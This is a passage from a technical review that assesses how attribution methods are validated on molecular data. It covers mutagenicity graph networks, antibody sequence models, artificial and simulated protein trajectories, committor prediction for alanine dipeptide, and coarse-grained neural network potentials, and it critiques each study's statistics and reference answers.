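Khasanova and Tetko compared the methods by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For molecules that contained the functional group, the distance was 0.0001 between integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, about 0.03 between occlusion and each of the gradient-based methods, and 0.32 to 0.36 between Grad-CAM and the rest. These distances measure only how closely the methods agree with each other. To judge whether the scores were right, they looked at pictures of the scored molecules. Four methods consistently gave the functional group the highest scores, while Grad-CAM also highlighted neighbouring atoms, sometimes more strongly than the group itself.

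They then trained the network on the Ames dataset, which records whether each of 7,255 compounds caused mutations in bacteria, and it reached an AUROC of 0.85. Nobody wrote the rule behind these labels, but chemists know many toxicophores, groups of atoms that often make a molecule mutagenic. In three example molecules, all five methods picked out the known toxicophore. This shows that the attributions are plausible, but it is a weaker test than the first because other parts of a molecule can also affect mutagenicity.

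Finally, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Agreement between the methods declined gradually as the network got worse, then sharply once its AUROC fell to about 0.65. They call this an "explainability cliff" and argue that disagreement between methods comes mainly from unreliable models. The decline was less abrupt on data about which molecules enter the brain.

The first stage supports their view that an accurate network makes explanations easier to get right. The evidence would be stronger with a recovery score, which they could have calculated from the atom patterns that produced the labels. B-XAIC calculated one, and integrated gradients averaged only 0.72, although on a different type of network and different tasks.

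The evidence for the cliff is weaker because it consists only of agreement between methods. GradientSHAP with a zero baseline averages integrated gradients over slightly noisy versions of that baseline, so the two methods should give nearly the same scores whatever the network has learned. These two and DeepLIFT agreed closely at every noise level, even when half of the labels were flipped and the training labels carried no information about the molecules. Khasanova and Tetko also rescaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1, and two sets of random scores spread evenly over that range have a distance of only about 0.25. Grad-CAM's distance of 0.32 or more could therefore mean no agreement at all.

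### Binding energies for each amino acid

A physical simulation can provide a reference that includes amounts. In *Attribution assignment for deep-generative sequence models enables interpretability analysis using positive-only data*, Frank, Widrich and colleagues (2026) used such a simulation to test an attribution method for networks that generate antibody sequences. An antibody is a protein that binds to a target, its antigen, largely through a short loop called CDRH3. They trained their network only on sequences that bind, to predict each amino acid from the ones before it.

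Their method, GAMA, applies integrated gradients to each of these predictions, both in the trained network and in the same network before training. Positions where the two sets of scores differ most count as important. GAMA gives each position one score for the whole dataset and does not explain individual sequences.

Frank and colleagues first generated 270 datasets of random sequences, each 16 amino acids long, and planted fixed amino acids at two to four positions, following rules that used "and", "or" or "exclusive or". They also mixed in sequences without the pattern. With "and", GAMA found every planted position when at least 80% of the sequences had the pattern. It did worse with "or" and worst with "exclusive or", where it was about as good as plain integrated gradients. Frank and colleagues put the miss rate of random guessing at 93%, which seems too high. Choosing k of 16 positions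 at random misses 1 − k/16 of the planted ones on average, or 75% to 88% for these patterns, so GAMA's advantage over guessing is smaller than they suggest.

The physical test used Absolut!, a simulator much simpler than molecular dynamics, which follows atoms as they move. Absolut! reduces the antigen to a discrete structure, tries every way a CDRH3 sequence could bind to it, and keeps the best one. It returns the total binding energy and the contribution of each amino acid.

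A yes-or-no list of drivers would lose much of this information. Suppose five amino acids contribute 10, 4, 1, 0 and 0 units of binding energy. One attribution scores them 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them 1, 2, 3, 0 and 0. Both place the three contributors above the other two, so both have an AUROC of 1 against the list, even though the second ranks the weakest contributor first. The rank correlation with the energies is 1 for the first attribution and 0.58 for the second. Using the energies also avoids having to choose a minimum contribution for an amino acid to count as a driver.

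Frank and colleagues trained a network for each of four antigens, using between 1,013 and 4,823 sequences from the strongest 1% of binders. They then compared GAMA's scores with the average energy at each position. For one antigen, the rank correlation was 0.74 (p = 0.004). The p-values for the others were 0.018, 0.08 and 0.196. Two of the four results are significant at the usual 5% level, but only the first is still significant after a correction for running four tests. The team had also chosen binding sites whose binders were especially alike, which should make the important positions easier to find.

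They still call the energies a proxy for the right answer, because a position's energy is not the same as its importance for binding. An amino acid that never touches the antigen can change the loop's shape and so determine whether the others make contact. The simulator would assign it little or no energy, but a network might rightly treat it as important.

The training task can also lower the correlation between GAMA's attributions and binding energy, even if GAMA describes the network correctly. The network learns which amino acids are common at each position among strong binders, and it is not given energies. If many different amino acids bind equally well at some position, that position may contribute a lot of energy but give the network little to learn.

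The same ambiguity affected the test on real data, 8,955 variants of the cancer drug trastuzumab that bind its target. GAMA gave high scores to positions 103, 104, 105 and 107. In the crystal structure of the original antibody, the contacts are at positions 102 to 105. No such structure exists for the variants, so the high score for position 107 could be an error, or the position could matter in sequences that bind a little differently.

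## Artificial trajectories with displaced atoms

A molecular-dynamics simulation of a protein produces a trajectory, a series of frames that each list the positions of all the atoms at one moment. Proteins work by changing shape, and biologists want to know which residues (individual amino acids) distinguish one shape from another. One way to find out is to label each frame with the protein's state, train a classifier to predict the label, and see which inputs its predictions depend on. In *Molecular Insights from Conformational Ensembles via Machine Learning*, Fleetwood, Kasimova and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on artificial trajectories for which they had chosen the distinguishing residues themselves. Later studies of real proteins build on their work.

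### A hundred atoms in a box

They made the trajectories as follows:

1. Place 100 atoms at random in a box whose sides run from −1 to 1.
2. Define three states. In each state, move ten atoms by 0.1 from their starting positions, using a different ten each time.
3. To make a frame, take the positions for one state and add random noise with a strength of 0.01.
4. Rotate the whole frame at random about the centre of the box.
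5. Make 1,200 frames for each state.

Fleetwood and colleagues built ten such models, each with new random positions, and computed the importance scores ten times for each. The displaced atoms are the drivers by design. The simulation first picks a state and then displaces those atoms according to it, much as a benchmark with planted shapes sets certain pixels according to the class.

The rotation imitates a molecule tumbling freely in water. Tumbling changes every coordinate but not the molecule's shape, so only the atoms' relative positions matter. In the main version of the test, all ten atoms of a state move in the same direction, as when one part of a protein shifts away from another. In a second version, one atom moves and the others rotate around one another in turn, like a twisting helix.

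Fleetwood and colleagues gave the methods the frames in one of three formats: the 300 raw coordinates, the inverse distances (1 divided by the distance) between all 4,950 pairs of atoms, or only the inverse distances from each atom to the next four in the numbering. To get one score per atom, they added up the scores of the atom's three coordinates, or of all the distances that involve it, and rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1.

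### Six ways to score the atoms

Three of the methods don't use the state labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of inputs that vary most across the frames, and an atom scores highly if it contributes a lot to them. The other two, an autoencoder and a restricted Boltzmann machine, are neural networks that learn patterns in the frames. Layer-wise relevance propagation then traces their output back to the inputs.

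The other three methods use the labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distribution of each input in one state with its distribution in the other states. A random forest learns to predict the state, and its scores come from the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the fraction of frames in a branch of a decision tree that belong to state j. A branch with equal numbers of all three states has an impurity of 2/3. If a split on one distance separates one state from the other two, the new branches have impurities of 0 and 1/2, or 1/3 on average after weighting by size, so that distance gets a score of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. An input that no tree uses gets a score of exactly zero. The last method is an ordinary neural network classifier with relevance propagation.

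Of these, only relevance propagation gives each frame its own set of scores, which Fleetwood and colleagues averaged over all the training frames. PCA and the Kullback–Leibler divergence describe the data without using a classifier, so faithfulness to a classifier's predictions does not apply to them.

### Two accuracy scores

Let ψ be the list of correct scores, with 1 for a displaced atom and 0 for any other, and let φ be the list of scores that a method returns. The first measure rewards a method for finding every displaced atom:

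1 − |ψ − φ|² / (|ψ|² + |φ|²)

The second rewards it for leaving the other atoms alone:

φ · ψ / |φ|

In the first formula, |φ|² is the sum of the squared scores. It is unclear which norm |φ| stands for in the second. If it were the usual vector length, √(Σ φᵢ²), a perfect attribution for ten displaced atoms would score 10/√10 = 3.16, which makes no sense as an accuracy. If it is the sum of the scores, a perfect attribution scores 1 and the measure is the share of attribution on drivers. The table uses this sum for 100 atoms, ten of them displaced.

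| Attribution | Finding all | Ignoring the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Five displaced atoms at 1, everything else at 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| All ten displaced atoms at 1, twenty others at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One displaced atom at 1, the other nine at 0.3, everything else at 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Every atom at 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The third attribution ranks all ten displaced atoms above the rest, but it scores worse on the first measure than an attribution with twenty false positives. This is because the reference assigns equal importance to all ten displaced atoms, whether or not they contribute equally to the classifier's output.

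### Raw coordinates and distances

The results depended heavily on the input format.

| Method | Raw coordinates | Inverse distances |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Worse than random guessing | Finds the displaced atoms |
| Autoencoder | Poor | Good, but behind PCA when given all the distances |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | Poor | Good |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Misses displaced atoms but highlights few others | Near perfect |
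| Random forest | Finds some displaced atoms and ignores the others | Near perfect |
| Neural network with relevance propagation | Finds most displaced atoms but adds false ones | Near perfect |

The neural network's advantage on raw coordinates was greatest when the atoms moved in the twisting pattern or when the noise was five times as strong, but the random forest and the Kullback–Leibler divergence often did slightly better than the neural network on distances.

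PCA failed because of the rotation. When a frame turns at random about the centre, the total variance of an atom's coordinates is its average squared distance from the centre. An atom at distance 1 therefore varies four times as much as one at distance 0.5. If the atom at distance 1 moves 0.1 outwards in one of the three states, its variance rises only from 1 to 1.07. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it mostly picks out atoms far from the centre.

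Distances do not have this problem. *Using Diffusion Maps to Analyze Reaction Dynamics for a Hydrogen Combustion Benchmark* (2023) gives the same reason for describing molecules by bond lengths and angles, which stay the same when the whole molecule moves or turns. In the main version of the test, the ten displaced atoms keep their distances from each other, so only the 900 distances between a displaced atom and one of the other 90 change. Each displaced atom is part of 90 changed distances, and each of the other atoms is part of 10. If all changed distances get equal scores, each displaced atom therefore gets nine times the score of each of the others.

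Each changed distance also adds to the score of an atom that did not move, so half of the total score goes to the wrong atoms. Rescaling removes this background if it sets the lowest atom score to 0. The near-perfect results may therefore be partly due to how the researchers converted distance scores into atom scores.

Fleetwood and colleagues concluded that the choice of inputs mattered more than careful tuning of the methods. It could also matter more than the choice of method, since PCA went from worse than guessing to finding all the displaced atoms, and the differences between the three methods that use labels almost disappeared. But changing the inputs also means training a new classifier on an easier problem, so the improvement does not show that relevance propagation describes a network better when the inputs are distances.

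PCA's failure also applies only to unaligned frames. *A review of geometric, topological and graph theory apparatuses* (2016) lists superimposing all the frames as the first step of a standard form of PCA for trajectories. *Revealing GRK5 Activation Features by Interpretable Machine Learning and Molecular Dynamics Simulation* describes aligning every frame before training a classifier on the coordinates. Fleetwood and colleagues left the frames unaligned because aligning different shapes of a molecule is often difficult. It is unclear how to superimpose two frames when part of the molecule has moved and the researcher does not yet know which part.

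### The atoms that the forest left out

On raw coordinates, the random forest did well at ignoring irrelevant atoms but missed some of the displaced ones. Fleetwood and colleagues infer that it had learned to predict the states without using all the relevant inputs. This is plausible because the ten atoms of a state always move together, so a few of them are enough to identify it. If the forest does not use an atom, a score of zero for that atom is correct, even though the first accuracy measure counts it as a miss. One could check this directly by returning the missed atoms to their starting positions and seeing whether the forest's predictions change.

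The neural network's false positives may also be faithful. Fleetwood and colleagues attributed them to overfitting, which would mean that the network had learned accidental patterns in those atoms and was using them. The network could also have used those atoms legitimately, to correct for rotation. A single coordinate cannot show whether an atom has moved or the whole frame has turned, but a network can distinguish the two by comparing the atom with others that stay in place. Those other atoms would then be suppressor variables, used to remove the effect of rotation rather than noise.

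The near-perfect results on distances are easier to interpret than these failures, because a method would be unlikely to recover the displaced atoms so well if the classifier were using other atoms.

### How closely the test resembles a molecule

Real atoms pull on their neighbours, so their random movements are correlated. In the artificial frames, each atom's noise is independent. This probably makes the test too easy, since Clark and colleagues found that attribution methods usually did worse when neighbouring pixels shared their noise. In a real protein, an atom next to a driver may also move with it and predict the state almost as well.

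The paper is also inconsistent about whether all the atoms received noise or only the labelled ones. If only the displaced atoms jittered, a method using distances could find them by detecting movement, without learning anything about the states.

Because the frames rotate but never shift, an atom's distance from the centre of the box is another clue. A network can calculate this distance from the atom's three coordinates, and it often changes when the atom is displaced. In a real simulation the molecule also drifts, so the distance from a fixed point would be useless.

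Fleetwood and colleagues also chose each method's settings, such as the size of a network or the depth of a tree, by how well those settings performed on the test. Nobody can do this for a real protein, so the published results are closer to the best case. The effect may be small, because they report that small changes in the settings usually changed the scores only a little and that very different settings could be about as accurate.

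The artificial atoms are not subject to any forces, and the order of the frames has no meaning. In *Combined Free-Energy Calculation and Machine Learning Methods for Understanding Ligand Unbinding Kinetics*, Badaoui, Buigues and colleagues (2022) included forces in a test with a known answer. They simulated movement along 25 one-dimensional energy landscapes, with friction and random kicks. One of the landscapes, which had two valleys, decided the label. They then mixed the 25 coordinates into 180 inputs, only 11 of which contained the deciding coordinate, and trained a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outcome from an early part of each trajectory. They report that their analysis identified the inputs tied to the deciding landscape. In their simulations, the label depends on where the movement leads, while in the artificial molecule it is visible in every frame.

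### Three real proteins

Fleetwood and colleagues then applied the methods to simulations of three proteins, with inverse distances as inputs. These proteins have no list of drivers, so the team compared the highest-scoring residues with what biologists already knew, which tests plausibility.

The first protein was calmodulin, which binds calcium and then attaches to many other proteins. A clustering algorithm had sorted the frames for one half of the protein into six states. The three methods that use labels agreed well on which residues were important, while the other three gave noisier results. The highest-scoring residues were mostly ones that differ little between species, bind other proteins or cause heart disease when mutated. This is encouraging but hard to weigh without knowing how many of the other residues also meet one of these criteria. The results also depended on the clustering.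 With five states instead of six, the random forest also gave a high score to residue V121.

The second was the beta-2 adrenergic receptor, a cell membrane protein that responds to adrenaline. The labels came from the simulations, because each frame either included an activating ligand or did not. The inputs were distances within the protein, so a random forest had to detect the ligand from its effect on the protein's shape. Most of the important residues were near the binding site, and many are known to interact with such ligands. Of the three, this is the closest to a test with a known answer.

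The forest also gave high scores to two residues at the other end of the receptor, where the receptor passes its signal to a G protein inside the cell. Fleetwood and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the ligand affects that distant site. The result could be a discovery or a false positive, and comparing the scores with known residues cannot show which. With about 40,000 distances and 2,674 frames, the forest could have picked up accidental patterns, although the researchers used cross-validation and averaged 30 runs.

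PCA, which did not use the ligand labels, highlighted the large movements that occur when the receptor activates. It also highlighted a floppy region near one end because that region moves a lot, although biologists do not regard it as typical of activation.

The third protein was the voltage sensor of a potassium channel, which changes shape when the voltage across the cell membrane changes. A random forest trained to distinguish five states gave its highest scores to four of the six positively charged residues on a segment called S4. Biologists already consider these charges crucial, but earlier work had defined the five states by the contacts between the positive charges on S4 and negative charges elsewhere. The result is therefore partly circular, because the forest recovered some of the residues that had determined its labels. It is reasonable evidence that the forest and its scores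 work, but weak evidence about how the channel senses voltage.

### A shortcut in the starting structures

In *Machine Learning of Molecular Dynamics Simulations Provides Insights*, Pavlova, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on input format in real simulations. They studied a group of four proteins from the shell of the hepatitis B virus and trained classifiers to distinguish three classes: the normal proteins, proteins with a drug or mutation that speeds up the shell's assembly, and proteins with a drug that makes them assemble wrongly. When the inputs were angles between helices, the classifiers were 96% to 98% accurate, and four of the five most important helices were in the spikes that stick out of the shell. When the inputs were distances between residues, accuracy was above 99%, and the most important pairs of residues were around the drugs' binding site. The random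 forest's scores were again concentrated in a few places, while the neural network's were more spread out.

The two sets of scores need not contradict each other, since they describe classifiers that had different evidence. More worryingly, when Pavlova and colleagues added up the distance scores for each residue, eight of the ten most important residues were away from the binding site. Their importance probably came from differences between the experimental structures that the team used to start the simulations.

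Every simulation with a drug that misdirects assembly had started from one structure, which no simulation in the other classes had used. The classifiers could therefore recognize this class by its starting structure. Pavlova and colleagues trained them on four fifths of each trajectory and tested them on the rest, so this shortcut would also work on the test frames, and high accuracy could not reveal the problem. They noticed it by looking at the trajectories around the highlighted residues.

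## Labels computed by molecular dynamics

Fleetwood and colleagues knew which atoms mattered in their artificial trajectories because they had chosen which ones to move. In a molecular-dynamics simulation, the researcher instead sets the forces between the atoms, the computer calculates how they move, and the label records what the molecule did. The researcher knows this mechanism exactly, but that knowledge doesn't directly identify the atoms that matter.

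### From a force field to a trajectory

A force field is a formula for the potential energy of a set of atoms. A typical one looks like this:

E = Σ K(b − b₀)² + Σ L(a − a₀)² + Σ M(1 + cos(nω − δ)) + Σ (C/r¹² − D/r⁶ + Q/r)

The first two sums model every bond length b and every angle a between neighbouring bonds as a spring with a preferred value. The third covers the dihedral angles ω, each defined by four atoms and measuring the twist around a bond. The last sum covers pairs of atoms that are not bonded, separated by a distance r. They repel each other when very close, attract each other weakly when a little further apart, and also attract or repel each other through their electric charges. Chemists fit the constants to experiments and to quantum-mechanical calculations on small molecules.

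A simulation then works as follows:

1. Place the atoms at their starting positions, often taken from a crystal structure, and give them random velocities that suit the temperature.
2. Calculate the force on each atom, F = −∂E/∂x, which pushes the atom towards lower energy.
3. Divide the force by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, and move every atom forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).
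4. Repeat from the second step, and save a frame at regular intervals.

Simulating one nanosecond takes two million steps of half a femtosecond each. Researchers usually let the system settle before they collect data. In *Investigating the hyperparameter space of deep neural network models for reaction coordinates*, Kawashima, Sato and colleagues (2025) put one small molecule among 1,683 water molecules, heated the system to 300 kelvin over 50 picoseconds, and ran it for another 1.1 nanoseconds to let it settle. Two runs from the same structure soon diverge if their starting velocities differ. Researchers call such runs replicas.

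### Known forces, unknown drivers

Suppose a particle jitters at random along a line between state A at 0 and state B at 1, with no other force acting on it. If it starts at position x, it reaches B before A with probability x. The position therefore determines the label, but nobody could tell this from the forces, which are zero everywhere. A short calculation gives this probability, but no such calculation exists for a protein in water.

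A plain list of drivers would also be of little use for a molecule. Every atom pulls on others, so moving almost any atom slightly will change the outcome a little. The important quantity is the size of each atom's effect.

A researcher can find out by changing the molecule, for example by twisting a bond or replacing an amino acid, and simulating again, or by relying on what earlier studies concluded about the same molecule. The second approach takes less work, and most of the studies below use it, but the reference is then only as reliable as those earlier studies.

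Force fields are approximations, so a simulated protein may behave differently from a real one. A test that uses only simulated data is still valid. If a force field makes a certain hydrogen bond too strong, the simulated molecule moves accordingly, and the labels are computed from those movements. An attribution that highlights the bond is then correct for the simulation. The error matters only if the reference comes from the laboratory, because a correct attribution may then disagree with it. For the same reason, the labels and any simulated reference should come from the same force field.

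### Active or inactive, bound or unbound

The simplest label is the condition under which a frame was simulated, such as an active or inactive protein. *ProtXAI* (2026) trains networks on distances between residues and uses relevance propagation to trace their output back to those distances. It covers apolipoprotein E4, variants of the clot-dissolving protein staphylokinase, and a reconstructed ancestor of the light-producing enzyme luciferase. In all three cases, the relevance scores recovered flexible regions that experiments support.

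A poster by Haddadi on apolipoprotein E4 and an ancestral luciferase compares attribution scores for the luciferase with B-factors, which measure how blurred each atom's position is in a crystal. The correlation was stronger in loops than in helices, which Haddadi takes as a sign that the network captured the motion of the loops more accurately. But a B-factor measures how much an atom moves, and a residue that moves a lot may not be useful for the network's prediction. In apolipoprotein E4, the highest scores were at the junctions between helices, and Haddadi concludes that these junctions are crucial for telling whether a small molecule has bound.

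*Revealing GRK5 Activation Features by Interpretable Machine Learning and Molecular Dynamics Simulation* studies GRK5, an enzyme that helps regulate cell receptors. The researchers ran three simulations of 300 nanoseconds from an inactive crystal structure and three from an active one, then trained a convolutional network on 60,000 frames. Of the 50 residues with the highest LIME scores, 21 were in the active site tether, a stretch of 25 residues that structural biologists already associated with activation. Fifty residues chosen at random from the protein's more than 500 would include only about two from the tether. Neighbouring residues tend to move together, so the 21 matches are not independent, but the result is clearly better than chance.

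LIME also highlighted two less studied regions. The researchers checked these by analysing the same simulations further and found, for example, that one residue in the α5 helix shifts by 12.2 ångströms between the two structures. But much of the protein also differs between the states. Two marker residues in different domains stay about 5 ångströms apart in the inactive simulations and are often more than 20 ångströms apart in the active ones. A network could identify the state from many such differences, and the check cannot show which of them it used.

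The network classified every validation frame correctly, but those frames came from 6-nanosecond blocks held out from the same trajectories used for training. *Spatiotemporal graph neural networks reveal conformational binding signature in protein dynamics* (Motta, Santini and colleagues, May 2026) shows that this kind of validation can overstate accuracy. A network trained on a single replica for each state was over 99% accurate on other frames from the same replica, but its accuracy dropped sharply on new replicas because it had memorized random peculiarities of those runs.

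Their own model, GISTnet-MD, learns similar internal representations for stretches of trajectory from different replicas of the same state, and different representations for stretches from different states. They test it only on replicas left out of training and score the residues with integrated gradients.

One of their experiments comes close to a test with a known answer. They simulated the enzyme T4 lysozyme in its normal form and with residue 99 changed from leucine to alanine, which is smaller and leaves a cavity. Both sets of simulations started from the same coordinates, so the mutation was the only systematic cause of differences between them. The team also deleted residue 99 from the network's input, so the network could detect the mutation only by its effects on other residues. The residue with the highest score was I78, which lines the cavity and helps control access to it.

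The cause of the label is certain here, but the network's input contains only the effects of that cause, and no list of those effects exists. Motta and colleagues rely on earlier simulations of the same mutant for evidence of I78's role. Simply ranking residues by their distance from the mutation could also do well on this test, because I78 is so close to residue 99 that it would probably rank near the top.

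Laboratory results would have made a worse reference. Experiments show that another residue, F114, can flip in this protein, but the region around it got low scores. Motta and colleagues explain that the flip never happened in their simulations. The network could not have learned it, so the low scores were correct, but a benchmark based on experiments would have counted them as errors.

Motta and colleagues got an unplanned test from simulations of the adenosine A2A receptor. They took the simulations from GPCRmd, a database of receptor simulations, and compared runs with an activating drug in place to runs with the drug removed. D52, an amino acid in the pocket where the receptor holds a sodium ion, scored highly. D52 had deliberately been given a different protonation state (with or without an extra hydrogen) in the two groups, because this change is a known feature of activation. The network's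 input contained only the identities of the amino acids and the distances between them, so the network must have detected the difference through its effect on the protein's shape. This is better evidence for the scores than a match with the literature alone, because the set-up of the simulations guarantees that the two groups differ at D52.

Retraining the network without D52 and its neighbours in the input lowered accuracy to about 70% and moved the highest scores to the drug's binding pocket. The drop in accuracy confirms that the removed residues carried information about the label. The new scores describe this less accurate network rather than the original one.

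They ran a similar test on PDZ3, a small protein domain that binds short peptides. With the binding site deleted from the input, the network was 60% accurate after training on the original five replicas and 76% accurate after training on an expanded set of ten. With ten replicas, the top score was at Val362, on the far side of the domain, where other studies had also found changes when a peptide binds. The rise in accuracy suggests that five replicas were too few for the network to separate these faint effects from noise.

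### How short runs estimate a committor

A committor is the probability that a molecule in a given configuration will reach state B before state A, whereas a state label describes where the molecule is now. The committor is close to 0 near A and close to 1 near B. Configurations with a committor of 0.5 make up the transition state.

To estimate a committor, researchers give the atoms random velocities, run a short simulation, note which state the molecule reaches first, and repeat this from the same configuration. If 53 of 100 runs reach B first, the estimate is 0.53. The standard error of an estimate from n runs is

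√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true committor. For 100 runs at p = 0.5, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. At p = 0.1 it is 0.03. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

This noise limits how accurate a network can appear on test data. Kawashima and colleagues, who used 100 runs per configuration, report a root-mean-square error of at most 0.009 for test configurations near the transition state. Label noise should make this error at least about 0.05, so the reported figure may be a mean squared error, which would correspond to a typical error of almost 0.1.

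### Two angles in alanine dipeptide

Most committor studies that use attribution start with alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms that flips between two shapes. Chemists traditionally describe the flip by two dihedral angles along the molecule's backbone, φ and ψ. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler tested this description in 2000. They took configurations from the top of the energy barrier on a map of φ and ψ. The committors of those configurations were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, whereas they would have clustered around 0.5 if these two angles governed the flip. They clustered only when the researchers included a third angle, θ, which measures the twist around the bond next to φ's.

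In *Explaining reaction coordinates of alanine dipeptide isomerization obtained from deep neural networks*, Kikutsuji, Mori and colleagues (2022) checked whether attribution methods would find the same angles. They used 2,000 configurations of the molecule in a vacuum, with 100 one-picosecond runs for each. They trained a network with five hidden layers on half of the configurations, using the sines and cosines of all 45 dihedral angles as its 90 inputs. They then applied LIME and SHAP to 30 configurations near each state and 30 near the transition state.

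The table gives the size of the highest score for any input that measures φ or θ.

| Configurations | φ, LIME | θ, LIME | φ, SHAP | θ, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near state A | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.059 |
| Near the transition state | 0.104 | 0.127 | 0.085 | 0.112 |
| Near state B | 0.162 | 0.097 | 0.131 | 0.068 |

Both methods ranked the same five inputs highest in all three regions, three for φ and two for θ. Only 20 of the 90 inputs measure twists around these two bonds, so five inputs picked at random would all come from this group about once in 2,800 attempts.

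The high scores for φ are unsurprising, because Kikutsuji and colleagues defined states A and B by ranges of φ and ψ, and a molecule cannot get from one state to the other without changing φ. θ scored well above ψ, which is more informative because both definitions use ψ and neither uses θ.

Kikutsuji and colleagues also point out that φ scores highest near the two states while θ scores highest at the transition state. SHAP scores can shift in this way even for a linear model, although the paper says that a linear model could not have revealed the shift because its weights are the same everywhere. The shift therefore does not show that the network uses the two inputs differently in different regions. For example, suppose a linear model's output is u + v, where u and v are the deviations of φ and θ from their averages. SHAP then gives each input its own deviation as its score. Near state A,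 with u = −2 and v = −1, φ's score is larger in magnitude. At the transition state the two deviations have to cancel, as with u = 1 and v = −1, so the scores are equal in magnitude.

A linear model with 91 parameters, compared with about 360,000 for the network, did about as well in other respects. Its predictions also passed the committor test, and its five largest weights were on the same five inputs.

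How convincing the match with θ is depends on how earlier studies identified θ. Kikutsuji and colleagues cite several, including their own linear fit to the same 2,000 configurations. Agreement with that fit shows little more than that two regressions on the same data give similar answers. The result from 2000 is a better reference because it came from checking committors directly, without any attribution method. Because it also came from simulations, it is the right kind of reference for testing LIME and SHAP on simulated labels, provided that the two force fields agree about θ. The argument would be circular if the aim were to learn about real alanine dipeptide.

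Kawashima and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten networks that had two to five hidden layers, with 100 to 5,000 nodes in each layer. The attributions were very similar, and φ and θ again ranked highest. This similarity is unsurprising because the outputs of any two of the networks had a correlation above 0.99, and networks that compute nearly the same function should get nearly the same attributions.

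However, the leading inputs were not quite the same as in 2022. Only one of the top three in the LIME analysis had been among the earlier top five. The other two measured the same twist around φ's bond but used different atoms. A benchmark that compared individual inputs would count this as a disagreement, but one that first added up the scores of all the inputs for each bond would not.

### Inputs that cannot change alone

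Overlapping inputs are a more serious problem when they include distances. In *Unveiling interatomic distances influencing the reaction coordinates in alanine dipeptide isomerization*, Okada, Kikutsuji and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of network on the same molecule with five sets of inputs. The table gives the typical error in the predicted committor on test data and the inputs with the five highest scores.

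| Inputs | Error | Top five, LIME | Top five, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dihedral angles, distances, bond angles | 0.130 | 5 distances | 4 distances, 1 dihedral |
| Dihedral angles, distances | 0.118 | 4 distances, 1 dihedral | 4 distances, 1 dihedral |
| Distances, bond angles | 0.117 | 5 distances | 5 distances |
| Dihedral angles, bond angles | 0.179 | 5 dihedrals | 5 dihedrals |
| Distances only | 0.103 | 5 distances | 5 distances |

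When distances were available as inputs, φ and θ moved down the list or dropped off it. The leading distances run from an oxygen atom on one side of the two bonds to atoms on the other side, so a twist around either bond changes them. They therefore describe the same motion in a form that was more convenient for the network, which predicted the committor best when it had only distances. A test that counted only φ and θ as correct would have given these attributions a very low score.

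It is unclear what would count as a driver among these inputs. An input is a driver if changing it alone can change the label. The largest network had 336 inputs, but the shape of a molecule with 22 atoms has only 3 · 22 − 6 = 60 degrees of freedom. If one distance changes while all the other inputs stay fixed, the inputs will usually describe a molecule that cannot exist, and no simulation can compute a committor for it.

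LIME makes such changes anyway. Okada and colleagues note that it ignores correlations between inputs and expect SHAP to be more accurate. But Kernel SHAP, the version they used, normally fills in absent inputs without regard to the ones present, so it also evaluates the network on impossible molecules.

A better reference would use motions that a molecule can make. The dihedral angles of alanine dipeptide measure twists around seven bonds. One could twist each bond by a few degrees, run new simulations, and compare the change in the committor with the change in the network's output. The difference between two committors near 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.5/n) if each is estimated from n runs. With 100 runs this is 0.07, which would hide a change from 0.50 to 0.55. With 800 runs it is 0.025. At 800 runs per committor, testing all seven bonds at 30 configurations would take 192,000 runs,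 including those for the original configurations, compared with 200,000 for the labels in the 2022 study.

References are harder to find when water is involved. For alanine dipeptide in water, Kawashima and colleagues added the water's influence on each atom to the inputs. The electric potential at a single hydrogen atom near the end of the molecule received one of the highest scores. An earlier study had found a related electrical effect, but for a different change of shape.

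Mori and colleagues also describe a network that predicts whether a sodium ion and a chloride ion in water will separate. The network had 1,296 inputs describing the ions' surroundings, and the dataset contained 7,600 configurations. The inputs with the highest SHAP scores described the water around the ions and correlated with two measures of water structure that earlier studies had found important. This result is plausible, but the network had not learned the transition state well. Where it predicted committors of about 0.5, the simulated values ranged from 0 to 1 without a clear peak in the middle. Even perfectly faithful attributions could therefore leave out whatever the network had failed to learn.

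### Networks that predict energies

A neural network potential replaces the force field in a simulation. It predicts the atoms' energy from their positions, and the derivatives of that energy give the forces. Attribution methods can split the predicted energy among groups of atoms.

If the training energies came from an ordinary force field, its formula would give the exact contribution of every pair of atoms, much as the Absolut! simulator does for each amino acid of an antibody. But researchers mostly want these networks for cases without such a formula, such as predicting quantum-mechanical energies or simulating coarse-grained molecules, in which one bead stands for several atoms. Even if the original atoms interact only in pairs, averaging over them can create effects that depend on three beads at once.

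In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) trained two types of graph neural network as coarse-grained potentials for methane and water, with one bead per molecule. They then applied a form of relevance propagation that scores walks, the paths along which messages pass from bead to bead. Adding up the scores of all walks that visit the same two beads gives the contribution of that pair, and doing the same for walks that visit the same three beads gives the contribution of that triplet.

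For both liquids, pairs of beads raised the energy at very short distances, as expected for molecules that cannot overlap. The network's design guarantees that the scores fade to zero at long distances, so this result does not show that the network learned it. Triplets had almost no effect in methane but a large one in water, which forms hydrogen bonds at particular angles.

To check the difference between the liquids, Bonneau and colleagues simulated them again without triplets, using models that contained only pair interactions and no neural network. The methane model reproduced the arrangement of the molecules, while the water model got the angles wrong. This is good evidence that water needs triplets at this level of detail and methane does not. It does not test whether the method assigned the right amount of energy to any particular triplet.

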